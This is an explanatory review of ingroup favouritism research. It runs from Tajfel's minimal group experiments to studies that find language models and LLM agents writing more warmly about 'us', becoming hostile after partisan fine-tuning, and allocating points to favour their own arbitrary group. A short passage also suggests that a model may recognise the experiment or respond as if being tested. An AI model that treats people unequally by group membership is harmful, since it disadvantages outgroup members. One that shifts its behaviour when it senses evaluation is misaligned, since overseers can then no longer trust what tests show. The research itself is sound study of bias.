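# Ingroup and outgroup bias in AI systems: arbitrary groups, party, religion and nationality

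## What group favouritism is and how it is measured in people

Ingroup favouritism means treating or describing one's own group better than another group without a relevant reason. The ingroup is the group a person belongs to, and an outgroup is any group the person does not belong to. Social psychologists have measured this tendency in people for more than half a century. Researchers now run versions of the same tests on language models, which learn to predict text from large collections of writing, and on image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They want to know whether a model favours one group over another when the groups are political parties, religions, nations or just meaningless labels.

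Of the groupings on that list, the meaningless label allows the cleanest measurement. Two parties differ in policy and two nations may have fought a war, so a preference between them could rest on something other than membership. Ellemers and Scheepers (2025) recount in *Intergroup Relations* that Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, planned to start with groups that lacked every feature that invites conflict, then add features one by one until conflict appeared. The first groups were meant to be a baseline, but they already produced discrimination.

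### Tajfel's experiments

Tajfel described the work for general readers in a 1970 Scientific American article, *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*. The participants were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one Bristol school. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the experimenters flashed dots on a screen, asked each boy to estimate how many there were, and then told him that he was, for example, an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". They had actually assigned these labels at random. In a second experiment, the boys judged 12 paintings, and the experimenters then randomly assigned them to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group".

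Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing small sums of money between two other boys. He knew the recipients only by code number and group, and he could never give anything to himself. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, call such groups minimal because their members have no contact, no earlier hostility and no conflict of interest. When both recipients came from the same group, the boys divided the money more or less fairly. When one came from each group, a large majority gave more to the one in their own group.

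That much leaves the motive open. A boy who gives more to his own group may want it to do well, or he may want it to do better than the other one. The payoff tables in the second experiment, which psychologists call matrices, pull these two wishes apart. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, works through a well-known example with 13 columns, of which the participant must choose one. The top row runs from 7 to 19 in steps of one, and the bottom row from 1 to 25 in steps of two. Suppose that the top row pays a member of the participant's own group:

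| Column chosen | Own group gets | Other group gets | Own group's lead | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Second from left | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Middle | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Far right | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

A boy who only wants the most points for his own group should choose the far right, even though the other group then gets more. A boy who chooses the far left gives up 12 of the 19 points his group could have had in return for a lead of six. A wish to enrich the ingroup cannot explain that choice. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning illustrates the boys' preference with a split of 8 to 3, chosen when each group could have had 13.

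Experimenters also present the same row with the participant's own group on the bottom. The far right then pays 25 to the ingroup and 19 to the outgroup, which gives the ingroup its highest payment and largest lead, and also the highest joint total. Someone who wants profit chooses the right end both times, someone who wants a lead moves from the left end to the right, and someone who wants equality stays in the middle. Blank scores each choice from 0 to 12 according to how fully it achieves a goal. His invented participant scores 10 for profit when profit and the lead favour the same end (a split of 21 to 17) and 3 when they conflict (10 to 7). The difference, 7, measures how far the wish for a lead pulled the participant away from profit. The same participant scores 10 and then 9 for the lead, so the wish for profit pulled them away from the lead by only 1.

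*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) found that the two groups' joint total had no significant influence on the boys' choices, that profit for their own group had some, and that their own group's lead over the other had the clearest influence. Tajfel and Turner acknowledge that fairness also mattered, and later data suggest that it can matter more than textbook accounts imply. Of the 32 people in Blank's own experiment, 15.5 mainly chose fairness (he counted ties as fractions) and 7 mainly chose a lead for their own group. The average pull towards a lead was 0.67 out of a possible 12, too small to distinguish from zero. The sample is small, but it suggests that a weak average can hide a minority who discriminate as much as the matrix allows.

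Later studies have found the same basic effect. Michael Billig and Tajfel repeated the experiment in 1973 and told participants that the sorting was random, but they still favoured their own group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found the effect in all 20 countries it covered, though the size of the effect varied between societies.

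The meaning of the effect is more open to dispute. Participants may simply have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Tajfel and Turner replied that, in reports collected after the sessions, only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and those few did not always act on it. They also asked why merely mentioning groups should lead people to expect discrimination rather than an even split. This is a fair reply to the charge of guessing, but it is a weaker answer to a second objection, which *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) raises along with the first. Outside the laboratory, people divide money by merit, need or past dealings. The experiment removes all of these, so participants have little to act on except the group label. Both objections also apply to language models, and guessing is probably a bigger problem for them, because Tajfel's experiments appear in many textbooks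 and a model may well have learned the expected answer from them.

Favouritism may also occur without groups. In *Group bias and discrimination*, Ramsey describes experiments with Deschrijver (2025) in which people gave 43.1% more money to individuals who matched them on some arbitrary outcome than to those who did not, although nobody had assigned anyone to a group. Billig and Tajfel's random groups suggest that favouritism does not require similarity, but Ramsey's result suggests that similarity may be enough to produce it.

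### Why people favour their own group

Tajfel and Turner explain group favouritism with social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so they try to make their own group come out ahead on whatever scale is available. In the experiments the only scale was money, and the theory explains why some boys accepted less of it for their own group so that their group would get more than the other.

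In the main rival explanation, Yamagishi and Kiyonari proposed that people favour their group because they expect favours in return, if not from the person they helped then from another member. The boys could not pay themselves, but each could expect his own group to favour him, and so had a reason to do the same. Ellemers and Scheepers note that favouritism shrinks when experimenters make participants depend on the outgroup for their money, and can turn into favouritism towards the outgroup. But people also rate the personalities and creative work of their minimal group more highly, where there is no obvious favour to return.

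An experiment with 139 participants challenges both accounts. Zuo, Chen and Zhao (2018), in *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism*, sorted people into groups of three by a sham dot-counting task and asked them to divide points between one member of each group. Participants' own points came from a random draw, so nobody could repay a favour. When anyone with enough points could win a bonus, participants favoured their own group, even though they reported little dependence on one another (2.62 on a seven-point scale). Expected repayment does not explain this very well. When only the top scorer in each group could win, the favouritism disappeared, and in a second study strong identification with the group did not bring it back, which social identity theory alone would not predict. Ellemers and Scheepers conclude that several motives contribute and that their weight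 depends on the task, which seems the safest reading.

According to realistic conflict theory, groups become hostile when they compete for scarce resources and friendlier when they need each other to reach a shared goal. The theory is most closely associated with Muzafer Sherif's studies of boys at American summer camps. It explains much about real conflicts but cannot explain favouritism in the minimal groups, which had nothing to compete for.

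All of these accounts assume a creature with interests or self-esteem, and it is doubtful whether a language model has either. A computer simulation suggests that favouritism can arise without self-esteem. Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, gave 1,000 simulated players random group tags and had each play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with ten neighbours. Each player in this game gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. The players learned from experience how likely a partner was to cooperate. When they kept a separate record for every neighbour, they cooperated about 84% of the time and the tags made no difference. When they kept a single record for the whole outgroup, one member's cheating counted against everyone with the same tag, retaliation spread, and cooperation remained stable only within groups.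 The players did pursue points, but they had no self-image to protect and no initial preference for their own tag, so the coarse record-keeping was enough to produce favouritism.

### Favouritism, derogation and stereotypes

Outgroup derogation means treating or describing another group badly. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues that it is separable from ingroup favouritism. In her study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa with Donald Campbell, almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness, but how highly a group rated itself was essentially uncorrelated with how much distance it wanted from outsiders. Favouritism and derogation are linked, however, when a group is under threat. Among Black South Africans, Duckitt and Mphuthing found that stronger identification with the ingroup went with more negative attitudes towards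 Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking whites.

Brewer also points to experiments in which participants hand out negative outcomes instead of rewards, and the usual bias nearly disappears. People seem more willing to help their own group than to hurt the other. The evidence is weaker than her summary suggests, because a later meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, which Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues review, found few studies that confirmed this asymmetry and others that found no such pattern.

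The matrices alone cannot show whether a person wants to favour the ingroup or harm the outgroup. A boy who gives his own group 7 points and the other group 1, instead of 19 and 25, puts his group ahead but also leaves the other group with 24 fewer points, and he could have wanted either result. To separate the motives, a researcher needs a neutral comparison, such as a recipient with no group. Favouritism then shows up as treating the ingroup better than the neutral person, and derogation as treating the outgroup worse than that person.

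A stereotype is a belief about what the members of a group are like. It can be positive or negative, as Oklahoma State University's *Social Categorization, Stereotyping, and Discrimination* explains. The University of Saskatchewan's *Psychology in Our Social Lives* distinguishes stereotypes from prejudice, which is an emotional reaction to a group, and from discrimination, which is behaviour, and notes that each can occur without the others. An image model that puts every Frenchman in a beret repeats a stereotype, but it does not necessarily favour or slight the French.

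### Three positions a model can occupy

The boys in Tajfel's experiments belonged to their groups, even if only because an experimenter had told them so. A language model's group membership is less obvious and depends on how the researcher sets up the test.

The kind of model also matters. Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict text. In post-training, they train it further on instructions and on human or AI preferences, which turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

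A researcher can give a base or post-trained model an opening such as "We are" or "They are" and score how warm or hostile the continuation is. The prompt doesn't assign the model to any group. The model continues the text as a writer who began that way might have, so warmer continuations of "We are" may only reflect how people write about themselves. Comparing base models with post-trained ones helps to show how much of the pattern comes from the original training text and how much remains after later training.

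The researcher can instead tell the model that it belongs to a group. In minimal group tests on language models, the group is an arbitrary label. In other studies it is part of a persona, an identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as "You are a Republican". A model that acts like a partisan when told to be one may only be following the instruction, so the researcher has to run the same task with the opposite identity and with none. Some studies use agents, which are language models set up to take actions and often to keep a record of earlier ones. That record can include how each group has behaved, in which case the researcher must separate the effect of the label from the effect of that history.

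Finally, the model can judge groups from outside, as when a user asks it to assess a job application or a political argument. The usual method is a label-swap test, in which the researcher gives the model two inputs that are identical except for the group they name and compares the outputs. If the model rates an argument higher when it comes from one party, it has treated the parties unequally, but the test does not show that it regards either party as its own. Brewer draws a similar line for people, arguing that hostility to a group by someone with no ingroup at stake is an individual attitude and not intergroup behaviour.

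## How models complete sentences about "us" and "them"

The simplest of these tests gives a model the first two words of a sentence and lets it write the rest. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 77 language models. Each model wrote 1,000 usable sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". The researchers counted "we" as the ingroup and "they" as the outgroup.

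The researchers discarded very short sentences and those that shared five consecutive words with another, which usually removed 40 to 70% of the raw output. A separate language model, trained by other researchers to judge the tone of tweets, then labelled each remaining sentence positive, neutral or negative. For example, it labelled a sentence positive when GPT-2 Large described "us" as a group of talented young people. It labelled a sentence about "them" collecting a fee for research as neutral, and a crude insult as negative. Ten other ways of scoring sentiment gave broadly similar results.

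The researchers gave each model two scores. Ingroup solidarity, their name for favouritism in this test, compares how often "We are" and "They are" sentences are positive. Outgroup hostility compares how often the two kinds of sentence are negative. The researchers calculated both scores with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with one factor while holding others constant. They held sentence length and word variety constant, since both can affect a sentiment classifier.

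### The odds ratio

The scores are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A value of 1 means no difference. An earlier version of the paper, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), gives the raw counts for the smallest GPT-2 model, from which the odds follow:

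| Opening | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Odds of positive | Odds of negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are" | 482 | 379 | 139 | 482 ÷ 518 = 0.93 | 139 ÷ 861 = 0.16 |
| "They are" | 271 | 454 | 275 | 271 ÷ 729 = 0.37 | 275 ÷ 725 = 0.38 |

The odds of a positive sentence are about 2.50 times as high for "We are" sentences as for "They are" sentences, or 2.53 times as high after adjusting for length and word variety (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 3.05). The odds of a hostile sentence are about 2.35 times as high for "They are" sentences as for "We are" sentences, or 2.34 times as high after adjustment.

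"We are" sentences were positive 48.2% of the time and "They are" sentences 27.1% of the time, so a "We are" sentence was about 1.8 times as likely to be positive, even though the odds ratio is 2.53. Hu and colleagues describe odds ratios as likelihoods when they pool their models, reporting that ingroup sentences were "93% more likely" to be positive and outgroup sentences 115% more likely to be negative. Those figures are odds ratios of 1.93 and 2.15. About 48% of "We are" sentences and 32% of "They are" sentences were positive, while 12% and 22% were negative. The gap is real and fairly large, but smaller than the reported percentages suggest.

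### Base models, post-trained models and human text

Fifty-six of the models, most of them base models, could continue the bare openings. All but four showed ingroup solidarity and all but six showed outgroup hostility. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

This form of the test does not work on many assistants. When given only "We are", GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed to have been cut off. The researchers therefore gave these models a random sentence from the web and asked them to write a new sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". With this prompt, most odds ratios were below 2 and several models had no detectable gap.

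| Source of the sentences | Prompt | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version (base) | Bare opening | 2.53 | 2.34 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | Bare opening | 2.12 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (post-trained) | Web sentence and instruction | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 (post-trained) | Web sentence and instruction | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Human text from the web | None | 1.68 | 1.70 |

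The two versions of Llama 2 were given different prompts, so post-training may not account for the whole difference between them. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early post-trained model, could handle both prompts, and the same model had a solidarity score of 2.61 with the bare opening and 1.29 with the web sentence. Google's Gemma-7B-IT went from 8.66 to 1.27 on hostility, while its solidarity score rose. The web sentence gives a model something else to write about, which may reduce the pronoun's effect.

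Three pairs of model families, such as OPT and its instruction-trained version OPT-IML, allow a fairer comparison because they completed the same bare openings. Instruction training lowered the hostility odds ratio by about a quarter and left solidarity unchanged. So post-training seems to reduce the gap, but probably by less than the Llama 2 figures suggest.

For the human comparison, Hu and colleagues took sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. The pooled odds ratios for these sentences were 1.68 for solidarity and 1.70 for hostility. Of the 56 models tested with bare openings, 44 did not differ detectably from the human average on solidarity and 42 did not on hostility. This does not show that the models match the human average, because 2,000 sentences per model may be too few to detect a modest difference, and the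 models' pooled odds ratios (1.93 and 2.15) are somewhat higher than the human ones. Still, base models roughly reproduce the pattern in the text they learned from.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and even the newest models on the list date from early 2024, several generations behind the assistants people use in late 2026. The results help explain how a model picks up such a pattern from text, but they are poor evidence of how large the gap is in a current assistant.

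### Training on partisan tweets

If the gap comes from training text, changing the text should change the gap. Hu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning (further training) 12 small models on tweets from US Republicans and Democrats, making a separate version of each model for each party. After training on Republican tweets, GPT-2 completed one "They are" sentence with "the evil Democrats who have failed America". The Democratic version generated "just as despicable as Trump supporters" as a description of its outgroup.

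Across these models, the solidarity odds ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the hostility odds ratio rose from 1.83 to 6.50. The pooled odds ratio for hostility therefore grew about 3.5-fold, although the paper's discussion describes the models as roughly five times more hostile after the training.

Partisan tweets are generally negative, so the odds of a negative "We are" sentence about doubled, but the odds of a negative "They are" sentence rose about sevenfold. The models therefore became more negative about "them" in absolute terms, as well as relative to "us".

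The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 on edited versions of the tweets. They removed half or all of the positive sentences containing words such as "we", the negative sentences containing words such as "they", or both. Removing half of either kind made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced both scores further, and removing all of both kinds lowered them to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, with almost no ingroup solidarity left.

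Removing only the positive "we" sentences from the training data also reduced measured outgroup hostility. One of the researchers, quoted by Devitt in *AI Mirrors Human Bias*, took this as a sign of the ingroup's role in discrimination against outgroups. But the hostility score divides the odds of a negative "They are" sentence by the odds of a negative "We are" sentence, so it also falls if the model becomes more negative about "us". Training without positive sentences about "us" might well have that effect, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the model wrote anything kinder about "them".

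The experiment is still a strong test of where the gap comes from, because the gap changed in both directions when the researchers changed the training text. It also suggests a practical remedy for developers who fine-tune models on social media posts, although the remedy would remove some opinions that people really hold.

### Real conversations

A laboratory prompt of two words is not how people use these systems. Hu and colleagues therefore searched two public collections of conversations for sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and scored them in the same way. WildChat contains conversations with ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 different models. Hu and colleagues break the results down by collection in the earlier version:

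| Writer | Sentences | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat models | 10,507 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| WildChat users | 2,453 | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| LMSYS models | 10,247 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| LMSYS users | 2,188 | 1.55 | 3.08 |

Across the pooled collections, the models scored 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility, while the users scored 1.86 and 2.58. Users were about as favourable to "us" as the models were, but more negative about "them".

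The WildChat result conflicts with the controlled test, where GPT-4 showed no gap. Hu and colleagues suggest that biased messages from users may draw out the pattern, or that the effect of post-training may weaken over a long conversation. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote some of the sentences, may also have a larger gap. Users' writing requests could also explain the pattern. A request for a company's "About us" page will produce cheerful sentences about "us", and a request for a complaint about noisy neighbours will produce negative ones about "them". The data show that the pattern appears in what users read, but not how much of it results from what they requested.

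### Chinese models

The English results could be specific to English. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, adapted the test to Mandarin and ran it on ten Chinese models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Baidu's ERNIE. They collected 297,600 responses. Three automatic classifiers voted on the sentiment of each response, and their vote matched human judgement on 83.5% of 200 sampled sentences.

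Written Mandarin has two common words for "they" when referring to people. 他们 is the default, used for men, mixed groups or people whose gender is unknown, while 她们 refers only to women. They sound the same but are written differently, so the researchers could test whether marking a group as female changed the result.

The gap appeared in nearly all the models, but it was often small. Many odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. If 30% of "they" sentences would otherwise be negative, an odds ratio of 1.2 would raise that to only about 34%. Base models generally had larger gaps than post-trained models, mostly because they were more negative about "them" and partly because they were more positive about "us". All the models received a web sentence as context, so a change of prompt doesn't complicate this comparison as it does the English one.

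Liu and colleagues also scored toxicity, because a negative sentence can be harmless criticism and a positive one can be patronising. They used Perspective API, a tool that rates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentences about "them" scored about 0.01 to 0.04 higher than sentences about "us". This small difference often remained even in post-trained models whose sentiment gap had shrunk. In several models, especially base models, sentences with the feminine pronoun scored higher for toxicity than those with the default one. The feminine pronoun's effect on sentiment was less consistent, and in post-trained models the two pronouns led to negative sentences at similar rates.

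The researchers also tested openings that named the group, in the form "As X, we are" and "As X, they are". They used 240 groups that matter in Chinese society, taken from a list in 13 categories in *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* (Liu, Bono and Pierri, 2025). The detailed sentiment results come from one base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Its odds ratios were typically above 1.4 for gender, race and nationality, and close to or below 1 for ethnicity and level of education. In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues nevertheless list education among the categories with the strongest bias, which contradicts their sentiment results. For sexual orientation, the toxicity gap was reversed, with higher scores for "we" than for "they".

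The results of a smaller check on Chinese conversations in WildChat differed from the English results. Users showed no clear gap, while the assistant's odds ratios were about twice as high as theirs. The assistants were OpenAI's models, so the check provides little evidence about Chinese models in use.

### A group attitude or ordinary usage?

*Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the English study, attributes the result to the models' training on human writing. But that explanation also fits a more modest reading, in which people who write "We are" tend to be presenting themselves and a model copies their warm tone without favouring anyone.

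Some of the sentences look like self-presentation. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to finish "we are" without a web sentence for context, it kept producing lines about being ready to tackle any challenge or happy to assist, which are stock phrases from company websites and customer service. The "they" in "they are" can refer to rivals, strangers, children or objects. English speakers normally use it after mentioning someone or something, so a model given only "they are" has to invent what "they" refers to.

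Sentiment is also an imperfect sign of attitude. One model wrote that "we" were sorry for an inconvenience, and the classifier marked the sentence negative, though an apology expresses no dislike of the ingroup. Similarly, a sentence saying that "they" are hungry and frightened could count as hostility even though it expresses sympathy.

The hostility score also lacks a neutral comparison. LLaMA-13B, an early base model from Meta, scored 7.90 for hostility, while OPT-30B, another Meta model, scored only 1.87. Yet 14% of LLaMA-13B's "They are" sentences were negative, compared with 36% of OPT-30B's. LLaMA-13B scored higher because unusually few of its "We are" sentences, just 2%, were negative. It is misleading to call that hostility towards "them". Across all 56 models, "They are" sentences were more often positive than negative.

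Hu and colleagues made some checks that bear on the objection. They sorted the sentences into 60 topics and found that "we" and "they" sentences differed in subject matter. When they controlled for topic, 44 of 51 models still showed solidarity and 37 still showed hostility, so the grimmer subjects of "they" sentences do not fully explain the gap. Some hostility scores shrank noticeably, however, with Llama 2 7B's falling from 3.87 to 2.36.

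They also gave the smallest GPT-2 openings such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and found gaps similar to those without a named group. Both sentences are about women, so it is clear whom "they" refers to, and the gap cannot come from preferring one set of people to another. It comes from whether the writer speaks as a member of the group. A psychologist could call that ingroup favouritism, since members are describing their own group more warmly. A linguist could answer that people describe themselves more kindly than they describe others, whatever group they belong to, and the prompt does not distinguish between these explanations.

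The results of partisan fine-tuning are harder to explain by pronoun usage alone. The grammar of "they" is the same in a tweet as on a company website, but hostility rose steeply after the fine-tuning, and the sample sentences named the opposing party. This suggests that a model can learn real hostility between groups through these pronouns. The smaller gap in an ordinary base model may not have the same source.

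Looking inside the models has not settled the question either. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched for the gap inside GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They ranked each model's internal connections by how much they contributed to the gap, then replaced the signals passing through the top 1% with signals from an altered prompt. The gap shrank by 3% in the smallest model and 36% in Llama 3, compared with 2% and 10% when they did the same to an equal number of random connections. The edits also made the models worse at judging grammar and predicting ordinary text. This could mean that the gap is part of how the models use language in general, but the evidence is weak because random edits did damage too. Prama and colleagues state that their results do not imply that a model has a social identity.

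On balance, the pronoun test is good evidence that models reproduce a difference in tone between "we" and "they", and that training can enlarge or shrink it. The evidence that an untuned model holds anything like a group attitude is much weaker. A better test would add a neutral opening, such as "You are" or "The people in the next room are", and would state who belongs to which group before the model begins to write. It would still measure only what a model writes about groups. Testing whether the model would give one group more than another requires a task in which it divides something between them.

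## One-off sharing of points between arbitrary groups

Tajfel's task is easy to adapt for a language model because the boys only had to read a booklet and choose a column, which a model can do with text. Unlike in the pronoun tests, the prompt states which group the model belongs to, and the model has to give points to someone.

### How the task works for a model

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that stays close to the original. The model plays a numbered student in Group A or Group B and knows only the number and group of two other students. It sees a matrix with 13 columns, where the top row contains the points for one student and the bottom row the points for the other, and replies with the number of one column.

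The score is the average column number over many trials. Column 7, the middle one, pays both students the same. Lower columns pay more to the student in the top row, where the researchers always put the member of the model's own group. An average below 7 could reflect favouritism or just a tendency to choose low numbers. Wang and colleagues therefore ran other trials, in which both students came from the model's own group or both from the other group, to see which columns the model chooses when group membership gives it no reason to prefer either student.

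Some researchers let the model split a fixed number of points freely instead of using the matrix. They score favouritism as the ingroup's share minus the outgroup's share, so an even split scores 0 and a 6 to 4 split in the ingroup's favour scores 0.2.

The label "Group A" may not be neutral, because a model has read a great deal of text in which A is the better grade or the first choice. Assigning half the agents to each group cancels out a preference for one letter, because that preference makes half of them look more biased and the other half less. Researchers can also swap the labels and repeat the test. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which studied whether models copy wrong answers from their own group, put the models in Group Blue and used Group Green as the outgroup. Swapping the colours gave the same results to within 1%.

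A sample of agents also differs from a sample of people. Tajfel tested 64 different boys, but 64 agents running on one model are the same system answering 64 times with slightly different prompts. A statistically significant result shows that this model behaves consistently, but is weak evidence of how other models behave.

### Early results with GPT-4

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) was an early paper to find group effects. In the February 2024 version, Leng and Yuan tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on games that economists had already run with people. GPT-4 chose between two ways of allocating points to itself and another player. Some prompts mentioned no groups, while others described the other player as a member of GPT-4's own group or of a different one. The table covers the five simplest games. In each pair of payoffs, the other player's points come first and GPT-4's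 second. The percentages show how often GPT-4 chose the more generous option.

| Less generous option | More generous option | Cost to GPT-4 | No groups | Own group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400 | 750, 400 | 0 | 87% | 80% | 0% |
| 400, 400 | 750, 375 | 25 | 7% | 47% | 7% |
| 300, 600 | 700, 500 | 100 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 200, 700 | 600, 600 | 100 | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 0, 800 | 400, 400 | 400 | 87% | 93% | 53% |

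The runs without groups provide the neutral comparison that Tajfel's matrices lack. In the first game, GPT-4 could give the other player 350 extra points without losing any itself. It usually did so when the prompt mentioned no groups, but never for a member of the other group, which looks like derogation. In the third game, it gave up 100 points every time for a member of its own group but only 20% of the time when there were no groups, so favouritism explains most of the gap between the two groups. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs per game. The researchers also set GPT-4 to give nearly the same answer each time, so the runs are not independent and small differences mean little.

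Leng and Yuan estimated how much weight GPT-4's choices gave to the other player's points, with the rest on its own. When GPT-4 was ahead, the weight was 0.37 without groups, 0.60 when the other player was in its own group and 0.33 when the other player was in the other group. In 2009, the economists Yan Chen and Sherry Xin Li had estimated 0.43, 0.47 and 0.32 for people. The gap between the two groups was nearly twice as wide for GPT-4 as for people, and most of GPT-4's gap came from extra generosity to its own group.

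When GPT-4 was behind, the weights were negative, meaning its choices favored the other player having less. The weights were −0.08 without groups, −0.05 for the ingroup and −0.22 for the outgroup, so here most of the gap between them came from treating the outgroup worse.

The weights describe individual choices only roughly. In the last game in the table, a weight of 0.37 makes keeping all 800 points worth 0.63 × 800 = 504, while an even split is worth 400. GPT-4 should therefore have kept the 800, but without groups it chose the even split 87% of the time.

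In the October 2024 version, Leng and Yuan extended the test to eight models. They formed groups by a colour drawn from an envelope, preference for one of two painters, hometown or school. Effects were largest in GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 70B, the two strongest models in the set. When the other player belonged to their own group, these models gave more weight to the two players' joint total and less to their own payoff. But a shared hometown or school is a real tie, and the results seem to combine all four kinds of group, so this version is weaker evidence about arbitrary labels. All eight models are now at least two years old, and the work matters mainly as the first sign that a model might respond to group membership in this way.

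### Agents in two arbitrary groups

In *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), Messi Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had each make a single allocation. Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that the agents favoured their own group, although they had never interacted with the recipients and gave up nothing by making the allocation. This is a label effect, favouritism produced by the group label alone, without any record of how the groups have behaved. Chen also cites Lee's work as consistent with stronger favouritism among members of a minority group, a pattern also found in people.

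Wang and colleagues ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and divided them at random into two equal groups. All the agents played students at the same school. The three matrices differed in how much the outgroup student lost when the ingroup student gained. In the double-penalty matrix, for example, two more points for the ingroup student usually meant four fewer for the outgroup student.

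| Matrix | Column 1 pays (ingroup, outgroup) | Column 7 pays (ingroup, outgroup) | Average column, one student from each group | Average column, both from own group | Average column, both from other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
| Equal-penalty | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Half-penalty | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |

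The agents stayed close to the middle columns when both students came from the same group, but moved towards the columns that favoured their own group when the students came from different groups. In the equal-penalty matrix, their average column of 4.17 gives the ingroup student about 15 points and the outgroup student about 9, instead of 12 each. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of this matrix, the agents moved towards the high columns, so a preference for low column numbers does not explain the result.

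The agents' written reasons fit their choices. With the half-penalty matrix, Student 32 of Group A chose column 7 both for two members of its own group and for two members of the other group, and called the result fair each time. When the matrix involved one student from each group, it chose column 1, which gave 19 points to its "classmate" and took 14 from the student in Group B, explaining that it wanted to support its own group member the most. This explanation shows that the agent had read the matrix correctly, though a model's stated reason doesn't prove what caused its choice.

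The half-penalty matrix produced the largest shift, perhaps partly because of its payoffs. In the middle column both students lose 2 points, while either end column gives the pair a total of 5. The agents passed up this gain when both students came from the same group, perhaps because they could find no fair way to choose who should lose. When the students came from different groups, the agents may have used group membership to choose.

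These matrices are less informative about motive than Tajfel's, because in all three, column 1 gives the ingroup student both the highest payment and the largest lead over the outgroup student. An agent that chooses column 1 may want to help its own group, or to beat or harm the other. The design also cannot be used to test whether agents would give up ingroup points for a lead, as some of Tajfel's boys did.

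The prompt also contains a line that could encourage favouritism. According to this line, the agent receives nothing in the current trial, but its final outcome depends on how others allocate points to it. The agent might then favour its own group in the hope of returned favours, which is how Yamagishi and Kiyonari explain favouritism in people. Removing the line would be an easy way to test whether it has this effect.

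After each trial, the agents also wrote a short reflection and kept it in memory, so the experiment is not purely one-off. Their choices between the groups increasingly favoured the ingroup as the trials went on, so part of the average effect may come from agents following their own earlier notes. The average for the first trials alone would better measure the label effect.

### When the other group is human

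Wang and colleagues then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. The favouritism disappeared. The average columns for one student from each group were 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95 in the three matrices, and none differed significantly from the averages for students of the same group.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which suppresses its usual favouritism only when it believes it is dealing with a person. In further tests, favouritism returned when the researchers led the agents to doubt that the other group was human. This explanation is plausible for an assistant trained to serve people.

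But the word "human" replaces an arbitrary outgroup with a meaningful one, and it may also lead a model that is playing a schoolchild to respond as an AI, perhaps one whose treatment of people is being tested. To show that humans in particular receive this protection, the researchers would need a comparison with another meaningful outgroup, such as pupils from a rival school. The result also comes from one small model, and no human will ever receive the points.

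### Has the model recognised the experiment?

A language model's training data probably includes accounts of Tajfel's results, which the boys in Bristol had not seen. The model may therefore favour its own group because it recognises the situation and reproduces the outcome those accounts describe.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised a general form of this objection, arguing that social behaviour which seems to emerge among language models cannot be distinguished from leakage of their training data. The minimal group task is especially vulnerable to this objection, because a model with a real tendency to favour its group would give the same answer as a model repeating the textbook result. Chen replies with an experiment in which agents favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so, which the textbook result does not predict. One-off tests cannot use this defence, because a single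 allocation has no earlier behaviour for the researcher to vary.

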